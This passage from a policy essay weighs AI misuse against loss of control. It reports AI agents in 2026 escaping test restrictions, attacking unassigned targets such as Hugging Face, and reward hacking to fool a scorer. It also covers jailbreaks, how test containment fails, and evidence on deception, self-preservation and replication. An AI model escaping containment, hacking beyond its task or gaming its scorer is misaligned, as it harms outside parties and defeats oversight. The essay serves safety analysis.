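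Supporters of open weights also argue that releasing weights helps defend against misuse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers and can use the same models to find flaws first. This is a serious argument about hacking by people, but it applies less well to an agent that attacks on its own, since the people running it may not know that they need to defend anyone.

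### Does restriction buy useful time?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks but doubts that anyone can keep such abilities restricted for long. Her main reason is that matching any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper, even as building the most capable model gets more expensive. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments that tried to restrict such abilities forever would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

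Toner would rather use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when that ability is widely available. Governments and companies could use that time to secure power grids, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She supports better forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive, and limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer.

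An early test came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong hacking skills. In between, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The delay was useful but lasted only about four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3.

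It is too early to tell whether that was enough time. Lambert (2026) had argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", made him less confident. He largely stood by his view but wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

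Toner limits her argument to misuse and is "much less sanguine" that adaptation will work against loss of control. Timing is one reason for doubt. A misuse buffer is the time between a careful developer having a dangerous ability and attackers getting it. With loss of control, the first developer to build the model may also be the first to lose control of it, so keeping the model from everyone else creates no buffer. OpenAI's agents had already begun to misbehave during training.

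The time gained by withholding can still help indirectly. Repaired software is also harder for an escaped agent to exploit, and a company that screens DNA orders might catch a suspicious one whether a person or an agent placed it. A delay also gives safety methods developed at leading companies time to reach less careful companies before those companies have equally capable models.

A developer that wants more time to prevent loss of control would have to delay its own use of a new model. It could restrict its own agents tightly at first, then relax the limits as it gathered evidence about the model's behavior. Toner's distinction between restricting a fixed ability and restricting the most advanced systems suggests another approach. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from running an older model, but they can limit how many organizations can train the newest ones. Fewer developers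 could then lose control of a frontier model, though the controls would not make the remaining developers more careful.

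## Can a safeguard against one risk make the other worse?

Yes, a safeguard against one risk can make the other worse, as happened in July 2026. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, filters meant to stop hackers blocked the company's own investigators. The tests that led to the break-in were also a precaution against misuse. Developers could have avoided much of the harm in both cases without giving up the precautions. Several other safeguards help against both risks.

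### Four relations between safety and security

Engineers who build power plants and aircraft have to protect the same system from accidents, which they call safety, and from attacks, which they call security. Two researchers, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, described four ways these aims can interact. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses the same four:

- Conditional dependency: safety depends on security, or the reverse. A fire alarm protects nobody if an intruder can switch it off.
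- Mutual reinforcement: a measure taken for one also helps the other.
- Antagonism: the measures or requirements conflict when engineers consider them together.
- Independence: neither affects the other.

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of engineering models, makes some of these definitions stricter. An unwanted event B depends on an event A if B always occurs when A does. Two events are statistically independent if the chance of both equals the product of their separate chances. If a laboratory has a 10% chance of a theft this year and a 20% chance of a spill, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%.

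The survey also found that standard fault trees and attack trees, which diagram how small failures or an attacker's steps add up to a disaster, cannot represent antagonism. An extra failure in these diagrams can never make things better, so they can't show that a broken lock lets in a rescuer as well as a thief. A team that plans with these diagrams alone could miss such a conflict.

Biohazard signs on laboratory doors are a simple example. According to WHO (2006), they used to name the agents inside. That helped people who needed to know the danger, but it also helped thieves find the agents. WHO's biosafety manual now recommends that signs give only the biosafety level, the responsible scientist and emergency contacts. The change makes theft harder, but a firefighter may have to telephone someone to find out what is in the room.

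Entry controls can also delay rescuers, so WHO advises laboratories to arrange emergency access while still keeping track of the pathogens. Self-closing doors and break-resistant windows serve both aims without such a compromise, and a backup generator can power both the ventilation and the alarms.

A security measure can also undermine safety. Glesner, Van Oudheusden and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bringing symmetry between and within safety and security cultures in high-risk organizations* that the "four eyes" rule, under which a second qualified person checks risky work to prevent sabotage, can breed suspicion and weaken the trust that a good safety culture needs. Their example illustrates the problem but does not measure how often the rule has this effect.

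Published examples probably overstate how common conflicts are. A systematic review, *From antagonisms to synergies*, found that researchers focus on harmful interactions and rarely study helpful ones. The National Research Council, in *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), expects a good security system to improve overall safety.

### Does alignment make misuse easier?

A more fundamental conflict may exist between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make the argument about AGI, by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. It goes roughly as follows:

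1. A misaligned AGI might take power from people, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal.
2. Alignment reduces this risk by making the system pursue the goals of some person or group.
3. Some of those people may have harmful goals, and an AGI that served them would give them enormous power.
4. A badly misaligned AGI would be much less useful to them, because they could not rely on it to carry out a long plan.
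5. Other things being equal, better alignment therefore lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Philosophers can dispute the first premise. An AGI might find more direct ways to reach its goals than seeking power, or might act on a collection of habits rather than consistently pursue one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AGI could take the direct route and also seek power, and that a system built on habits could still learn that power is useful. They consider the premise credible but not established.

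They also deny that the conclusion follows from the meaning of "alignment". A system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would not harm any of them on its operators' behalf. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still be a poor tool for a would-be dictator, for example because its goals match its operators' present wishes and don't change when those wishes do.

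A partially aligned system could also pose both dangers at once. It might follow instructions well enough to help with a catastrophic attack and still be prone to escaping control. The models in the July incidents were a milder case, since they were very good at the hacking they were told to do but also attacked targets nobody had assigned.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the effect of alignment work on misuse a "contingent empirical question". The effect depends on the technique and on who can use it. One common technique trains a model on ratings of its answers. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, a version of this technique, acknowledged in 2022 that their method could also make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Another technique directly changes a model's internal activity, for example to make the model more or less honest. Customers normally can't do this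 to a closed model, but its developer can, as can anyone who steals its weights or downloads an open-weight model.

The argument is plausible but includes no measurement of the effect. Alignment research may also add less than the argument implies, because companies would teach models to follow instructions anyway, since customers pay for that. It would be useful to train the same model with and without a particular alignment technique, then measure how much each version helps a simulated attacker and how often each oversteps when working alone.

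Some work to prevent loss of control should largely avoid the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest making models' behavior more stable under unusual or hostile inputs, and monitoring and restricting models that may be misaligned. Neither approach has to make a model more obedient to a criminal. They also expect many governance measures, such as outside risk assessments and reducing competitive pressure to release models quickly, to lower both risks. They add that alignment could still be worth doing even if it always made misuse more likely.

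### Can models simply refuse?

One reply is that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests but otherwise follow its operators, as companies already do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Refusals are also weak protection against the developer's own staff, who know how to retrain the model.

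Later evidence partly supports this objection. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. But safeguards vary a good deal. Anthropic's researchers found that the simple techniques that usually worked on the open-weight GLM-5.3 failed against protected Claude models. Refusals can therefore make misuse harder for people who must use a developer's service, but they do much less against someone who has the weights.

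Strengthening a model's refusals could make the model harder to correct. To be fully reliable, a model would have to keep refusing even when a malicious operator tried to retrain it. But developers also want models to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or repurpose them. A model can't easily resist retraining by criminals while accepting it from its developer, especially if the criminals work for the developer. This conflict isn't serious with today's refusals, because a model that declines a request doesn't usually stop anyone from changing it. It would become serious if developers gave a capable agent the goal of protecting its own values.

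### How filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators

Refusals and filters can also block people who are trying to stop an attack. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company analyzed the July break-in before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Investigators then wanted AI agents to review a log of more than 17,000 events, work out what the attackers had done and list the passwords and keys they had touched.

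The company first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

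This is a clear case of antagonism, because a safeguard against human hackers hindered the response to AI agents that no human had told to attack. The replacement was an open-weight model, so its developer could not have blocked the work. Releasing such models makes misuse harder to control, but here it helped people deal with a system that had escaped its developer's control.

The harm was probably limited. The filters did not prevent Hugging Face from detecting the break-in, and the company did not report how much time it lost. A smaller company without the staff or computers to run a large model might have fared worse.

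Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His complaint is fair, although his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, went too far in concluding that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." A filter that inconveniences an investigator may also stop an attacker who lacks the skill to run an open model. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

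It advised companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on their own computers. This advice is sensible because it works whatever the commercial providers block.

### Has verified access fixed the problem?

Verified access has only partly fixed this problem. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program and encouraged other defenders to apply. An approved company should be able to submit attack code with fewer refusals, but a company that learns during an attack that it needs approval may not get it in time. Anthropic's November offer of Mythos 5.2 was for US public-sector teams, so a private company would need another arrangement.

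Approval from one provider doesn't apply to another provider's models, and it doesn't help a company that wants to keep stolen credentials on its own machines. No one appears to have published a test of whether approved defenders can complete a real investigation without refusals. Providers could run one by giving approved teams logs from past attacks and counting how many legitimate requests the providers' filters block.

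Lifting filters for verified users also removes a check on the model, as in AISI's tests. But a model analyzing logs needs far less freedom than an agent in a hacking test. Providers could let a verified investigator submit malicious code while giving the model no internet access and no way to run the code.

### Do tests for misuse create a hazard?

Developers test a model's hacking ability largely to learn how dangerous it would be if misused. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If developers turn off the usual filters for such a test, they are telling a capable model to attack something while removing some of the protections that would normally stop it. If the model can also reach the internet, it could do real harm.

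The Hugging Face and AISI incidents began this way, and so did others. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular, a security company, in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. It seems to have believed that the site was part of the test, so the incident is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake than to misalignment.

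These cases show that misuse tests can be hazardous, but not that they are the only source of the hazard. OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions in May, during training on ordinary tasks. According to OpenAI, one had to fill in a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files, and another needed a missing protein database. A company that stopped all its hacking tests would still have to contain agents like these.

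There are strong reasons to test a model with its filters off. A test with the filters on would partly measure the filters, which an attacker who stole the weights or found a jailbreak would not face. Company safety thresholds depend on tests without filters, as does the voluntary federal review of models with strong hacking skills. Without these tests, a developer would have to guess which safeguards a model needs.

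### The comparison with defensive pathogen research

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to defend against them have the same problem. Scientists can't test a treatment for anthrax without anthrax, and the work creates chances for accidents and theft. The CDC laboratory responsible for the 2014 anthrax scare specialized in responding to bioterrorism. If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, they also came from someone who worked on defenses.

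Work on the most dangerous biological agents has been limited to very few places under outside supervision. For example, WHO scrutinizes research at the two centers that keep smallpox and regularly assesses each site's safety and security. AI has no equivalent. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular each ran dangerous tests in their own environments, and each environment failed in a different way. A small number of inspected test sites could be safer, though independent testers might lose access if developers controlled the sites.

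The comparison has limits, because a model already exists when its developer decides whether to test it, while a more transmissible virus won't exist in a laboratory if its scientists decide not to make it. Deciding not to test the model leaves the developer knowing less about it. The case for testing an existing model is therefore stronger than the case for many gain-of-function experiments.

The case for testing is weaker when the developer makes a model more dangerous to test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test creates a new hazard, much as a gain-of-function experiment does, so the developer should have to show that testing a less dangerous version would not answer the question. The developer can also delete the altered model afterwards, if it has kept track of every copy.

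Containment is also less dependable for an agent, which may try to escape if that would help it finish its task. A barrier that has held for months may fail against a more capable model.

### Making the tests safer

Testers can switch off misuse filters without switching off every other control. To measure how well a model can hack an assigned target, they only need to let it attack that target. A separate system can block connections to everything outside the test without lowering the score for legitimate attempts. It should also record what it blocks, because a model's attempts to leave the test are important evidence about loss of control.

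After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how outside testers agree on a test's scope, isolate it, handle credentials, monitor agents, decide when to stop and notify others of an incident. Past failures suggest specific rules for most of these:

- Say what agents may do with any internet access they get. AISI named the systems its agents could attack but did not say how they could use the open internet.
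- Give fictional targets addresses that can't belong to anyone. Internet standards reserve some endings for this purpose, such as ".test".
- Give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI identified hard tasks "without a safe exit" as one cause of the Hugging Face attack, so testers could let agents report that they are stuck and end the run.
- Decide in advance which alerts stop a test. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June alert.

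Safer tests will have drawbacks. AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and an isolated test might underestimate what a model can do. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying local copies of common tools. Safer testing can also delay research. In August, OpenAI kept many hacking-related research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That delay is reasonable for a developer whose agents have already attacked another company.

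### Sorting the AI controls

The table applies the four relations to the main AI controls. Some of the classifications depend on how a developer uses the control.

| Control | Relation between the two aims | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a misbehaving model | Dependency | A developer can stop only the copies it controls, so shutdown depends on preventing theft of the weights |
| Lifting filters for verified users | Dependency | With fewer filters, safety depends more on containing and monitoring the agent |
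| Security for model weights | Reinforcement | The same barriers hinder a thief and a model that tries to copy itself |
| Removing dangerous training data | Reinforcement | Neither a user nor the model can easily use a skill the model lacks |
| Narrow permissions for agents | Reinforcement | They limit the damage from both a hijacked agent and a misaligned one |
| Identity checks on customers | Mostly independence | They assess the customer and don't change how the model behaves |
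| Hacking filters on commercial models | Antagonism in incident response | They can block people investigating an attack by an AI agent |
| Withholding weights from the public | Partly antagonism | It keeps a model from attackers, but also from outside alignment researchers and defenders who need to run it themselves |
| Misuse tests with safeguards off | Antagonism, unless other controls stay on | They measure what an attacker could do but give the model more opportunity to cause harm |
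| Training models to follow instructions | Possible antagonism, of unknown size | It may make a model easier to control for both honest and malicious operators |

A conflict in one setting can disappear in another. Filters like those that blocked Hugging Face's investigators could have helped OpenAI catch the attacking agents. Menon and Vidalis's *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* recommends resolving such conflicts through defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that none has to prevent every harm alone. A developer that monitors what its agents do can loosen a filter for a verified investigator, because the filter is no longer the only protection against harm.

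## Do the two risks compete for money, staff and political attention?

There is little evidence so far that work on AI misuse takes money from work on loss of control, or the reverse. But the evidence is limited because the main government institutes don't break down their published budgets by risk. Biology also suggests that spending to reduce one risk can increase the other, even if nobody's budget shrinks.

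### Telling competition from a shared gain

Suppose a government institute spends £40 million a year on misuse and £20 million on loss of control, and then a terrorist uses AI in an attack. If the next budget is still £60 million but misuse gets £45 million, the two risks are competing for a fixed budget, and funding for loss of control falls by £5 million. If alarm about misuse instead raises the total to £90 million, and loss of control gets £25 million, both gain funding, even though loss of control's share falls from 33% to 28%.

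To test whether the two risks compete for money, a researcher would need data on an AI safety institute's spending on each risk for several years before and after an event that caused alarm about only one of them. Budgets for AI safety might have grown anyway, so it would help to compare the institute with one in a country where the event got little attention.

Staff need to be counted separately from money, because two teams recruiting from the same thirty specialists can both get larger budgets while one of them shrinks. Political attention is even harder to measure, because a minister who mentions both risks in a speech may be building support for both or splitting the same amount of time between them.

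### Biodefense spending after 2001

NIH's budget for biodefense research rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the middle of the decade. Some scientists saw this as competition for research money. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to NIH's director, complaining that grants for research on possible biological weapons had risen sharply while grants for work on other microbes had fallen. NIH replied that Congress had added the money specifically for biodefense, so other fields would not have received it. Grant counts could not settle the argument because it depended on what Congress would have done without the 2001 anthrax letters.

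That dispute was about defense and basic research, not attacks and accidents. Spending on accident prevention is harder to total because it is spread across budgets for buildings, equipment and salaries.

Biodefense money also paid for more laboratories. The Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reports that the number of biosafety level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

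With 3.3 times as many laboratories, the accident rate per laboratory would have to fall by about 70% to keep the expected number of accidents the same. New laboratories may do worse than average at first. Experts interviewed for GAO's 2007 testimony *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* said that human error creates some risk in every such laboratory, and more where staff are less experienced. More laboratories also mean more insiders who could steal a pathogen, so defensive spending can also increase the risk of an attack.

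For the 2007 testimony, GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked the total number of high-containment laboratories. None had that job, so none was responsible for determining the risk from the growing number of laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*. Laboratories that worked only with unlisted germs, which then included the SARS virus, did not have to report mishaps.

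In 2009 GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser choose a single body to determine how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, how many it had and what their combined risk was. In a follow-up, GAO said the lack of national standards for building and running these laboratories had increased the risk of accidents. The growth in laboratories had followed each agency's mission and available funding rather than a common strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, which covered a further GAO report in 2014.

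Biodefense money probably also made some work safer. It paid for modern buildings with better barriers, and NIH supported a program to train biosafety professionals. Work that moved from an open bench to a well-run high-containment laboratory probably became less dangerous. The select agent program has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, which is consistent with this.

Each experiment could have become safer while the number of experiments grew faster. Nobody can say which effect was larger because, according to GAO's later summary of its findings, no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories existed or their combined risk. Governments that pay for more AI hacking tests could repeat this mistake if they don't also count the tests and the escapes.

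### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks to security, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, although the change sounds like a shift toward misuse.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk. Three of them (cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science) mainly concern people who use AI to do harm. A fourth, autonomous systems, covers AI that acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight, including misuse that escalates out of control. The other two, human influence and societal resilience, could involve either risk. By June 2026 the institute also listed alignment and control among its research areas, along with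 tests of whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight.

The institute then had £66 million a year, about $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Its public description doesn't break down either figure by risk. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund for alignment research, with roughly £15 million, which is the clearest figure for one risk.

Counting published tests does not show how effort is divided between the two risks. The research agenda mentions more than 80 automated cyber tests and 50 tasks on self-replication, but one realistic test of an agent can take more work than dozens of short ones. Some work is also relevant to both risks. For example, AISI's hacking tests in July 2026 produced detailed evidence about a model overstepping its instructions.

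### British spending after the July incidents

In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million in funding, mostly to defend against health and security threats from AI. The largest share was for biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the package also included extra money for AISI.

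| Item | Amount | Which risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect biological threats | £100 million | Mainly misuse, though detection also helps with accidents and natural outbreaks |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | £65 million | The same |
| Additional money for AISI | £120 million | Both, in unknown proportions |

If the £120 million covers three years, it adds £40 million a year to AISI's budget, or about 60% of what its budget was in June.

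The new funding looks more like a shared gain than competition between the two risks. It came after agents had attacked outside systems unprompted, which raised concern about AI safety. The largest share went to biosecurity, but the AI Security Institute's (AISI) budget also grew. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the increase. The government said the money was to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and it might have funded that anyway. The effect on loss-of-control work depends on how AISI divides its share. In October AISI still described its technical staff as "over 100", a figure too rough to show whether any team had grown.

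Loss of control did get attention from the top of government. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says his main principle is that humans always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants a G-20 agreement in 2027. He also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack the week before on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

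At least at that hearing, loss of control stayed on the agenda despite a new case of misuse. But a speech is easy to make, and AISI's next budget would be better evidence if it showed how much money followed.

### The American testing center

The US counterpart has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the department calling it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, following the September order on "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the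 term more aspirational than accurate.

The center's renaming did not add loss of control to its remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center's 2025 description gave the same three examples, so the July incidents don't appear to have changed its official priorities. The wording allows for other risks, and the center's research blog covers agents that cheat on evaluations, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began.

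Other duties may take more of the center's time away from loss-of-control work than misuse does. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading the use of AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Staff who work on export promotion have less time to test for either risk.

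The center's budget is also much smaller than AISI's, though published figures differ:

- Congress allocated it $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).
- NIST (2026) gave its funding as $11.0 million and requested an increase to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027.
- IFP, a policy institute, put its operating budget at $15 million.

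The figures may differ because the sources count different things. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, which is far more than even the highest of these figures.

The 2027 request would give the center another $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. This shows AI competing with other scientific work for a limited budget, but it doesn't show misuse and loss of control competing with each other. NIST justified the increase by citing the need to speed up AI innovation and secure American dominance of the market, so we can't count the money as safety spending without more detail.

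Outsiders may also find it harder to estimate how much work the center does on each risk if it publishes fewer results. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The letter came a few weeks after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal review centered on hacking.

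Most spending on AI safety probably takes place inside companies, where even less data is available. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish what they spend on each risk.

### What public benchmarks measure

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are another way to see where effort goes. We can compare the risks they cover with those listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code must assess at least four risks, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

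Misuse and loss of control both gained attention when negotiators argued over the code. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The final list of four risks, which includes weapons and loss of control, consists largely of traditional AI safety concerns. People worried about discrimination could reasonably feel that their concern lost attention.

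*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that developers should evaluate under the code. The researchers used several language models to sort nearly 195,000 benchmark questions into the code's categories. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, which are all central to loss of control. An early version of the paper put coverage of loss of control as a whole at 0.4% and of cyber offense at 0.8%.

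These figures are not evidence that misuse had crowded out loss of control, because the benchmarks neglected both. A more likely explanation is that factual questions are easy to write and grade, while a test of self-replication needs a simulated network and a way to contain the agent. The share of questions is also a poor measure of effort. Fifty difficult agent tasks could reveal more about loss of control than 50,000 multiple-choice questions, and a survey of common public benchmarks leaves out tests that governments and companies keep private.

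It is unclear whether coverage has improved since 2025. Researchers have built more tests of agents, including AISI's self-replication tasks and the hacking tasks in ExploitGym, but a few new tests would barely change the percentages. Repeating the study with the same categories and weighting each test by the work it requires would give a better answer.

### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

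An institute with limited money has to decide how far to trust the evidence for each risk. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to judge this systematically in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They chose 19 studies and sorted the findings under eight properties that researchers consider important for an AI system to escape human control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in total.

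Three of the researchers rated every assessment on three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity:** does the study measure what it claims to? A model that recognizes a test may only have memorized it.
- **Content validity:** does it cover the whole property? Copying a file is only one step in self-replication.
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. One "insufficient" rating made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible" if the finding supported it, or "highly implausible" if the finding counted against it. With fewer "reasonable" ratings, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the assessments for each property and checked how stricter or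 more lenient raters might have changed the result.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Strict to lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
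| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing, for example, that it is in a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
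| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The overall judgment is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the odds of a catastrophe. The experiments often relied on artificial situations or pushed the model toward a goal, and none received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The only assessment with a "highly" rating provided evidence against the risk, because models did poorly on situational awareness tasks.

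Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of their method's weaknesses. They picked influential studies instead of searching for every relevant one, which probably favored striking positive results. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the ratings, though at least two agreed on nearly all. The study also leaves out passive loss of control and doesn't model how the properties might combine. An agent that is fairly good at both deception and replication could be more dangerous than one would expect from testing each ability separately.

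The review's biggest limitation in late 2026 is that it covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it includes neither of the July 2026 incidents. Those incidents bear directly on one doubt raised in the review, whether reward hacking would appear without artificial prompting. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in an unprompted attempt to fool their scorer. This is strong evidence that reward hacking can occur in real development work, although an incident is not a controlled experiment and can't show how common the behavior is.

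### Two warnings for people who set budgets

Uuk and colleagues warn against applying one standard of evidence to every risk. Loss of control may look less well supported than a risk with a simpler chain of causes, even if it is just as dangerous. The most convincing test of self-replication would be to release a capable model on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it, which no responsible researcher would do. A regulator that only funded work on risks with realistic demonstrations would therefore tend to underfund work on risks that are too dangerous to demonstrate.

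They also warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. Overestimating the risk of loss of control could take attention from more immediate and measurable harms, while underestimating it could leave safeguards lagging behind capabilities. They want regulators to keep investing in better evidence and to analyze loss of control separately from misuse.

The two warnings are hard to follow together because Uuk and colleagues don't say how much lower the standard should be for loss of control. Without a limit, an advocate could excuse almost any lack of evidence by calling the risk too dangerous to test. Evidence about misuse can also be hard to get. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so evidence for that kind of misuse is plentiful, but researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus with a chatbot's help, and biosecurity experts have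 long struggled to estimate the risk of a biological attack.

A regulator could start with tests that inform decisions about both risks. Uuk and colleagues point out that persuasion and autonomous replication matter for misuse as well as loss of control. If an agent can copy itself to an outside server and stay hidden, a criminal might use it for an attack that is hard to shut down, and its developer might be unable to stop the agent. The regulator could fund that test from one budget without first deciding which risk deserves more money.

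## Should misuse and loss of control be governed separately?

People who work on frontier AI policy support many of the same measures, such as narrow permissions for agents and better monitoring, but they disagree about what should trigger a duty. The four main answers are the type of risk, the model's abilities, the specific harm a regulator wants to prevent, and a separate warning sign for each risk. The choice matters most when only some of these triggers would apply, as with a very capable model that never reaches a customer.

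### Four answers

One answer is to analyze and regulate each risk separately. Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment in its own planning, and NAVER, a South Korean internet company, divides the harms people worry about into loss of control and misuse. Uuk and colleagues recommend more narrowly that the evidence regulators expect should depend on the type of risk. Supporters can argue that loss of control needs its own duty because a duty to vet customers does nothing about an agent in an internal test. But a two-way split doesn't guarantee good coverage. Stelling and colleagues scored NAVER at 25% for covering known risks, partly because it left out nuclear weapons, manipulation and AI that does AI research. Analyzing the risks separately also doesn't by itself require separate regulators.

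Another answer is to base duties on what a model can do, whoever directs it. If a model can design a pathogen, its developer should secure and contain the model, whether a terrorist might use it to do so or it might do so on its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) comes close to this view. It groups loss of control with help in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because both are "inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities." However, it uses this grouping to sort existing laws and doesn't propose it as a basis for new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) does propose linking responsibilities to capability thresholds, but only for AI used in biology.

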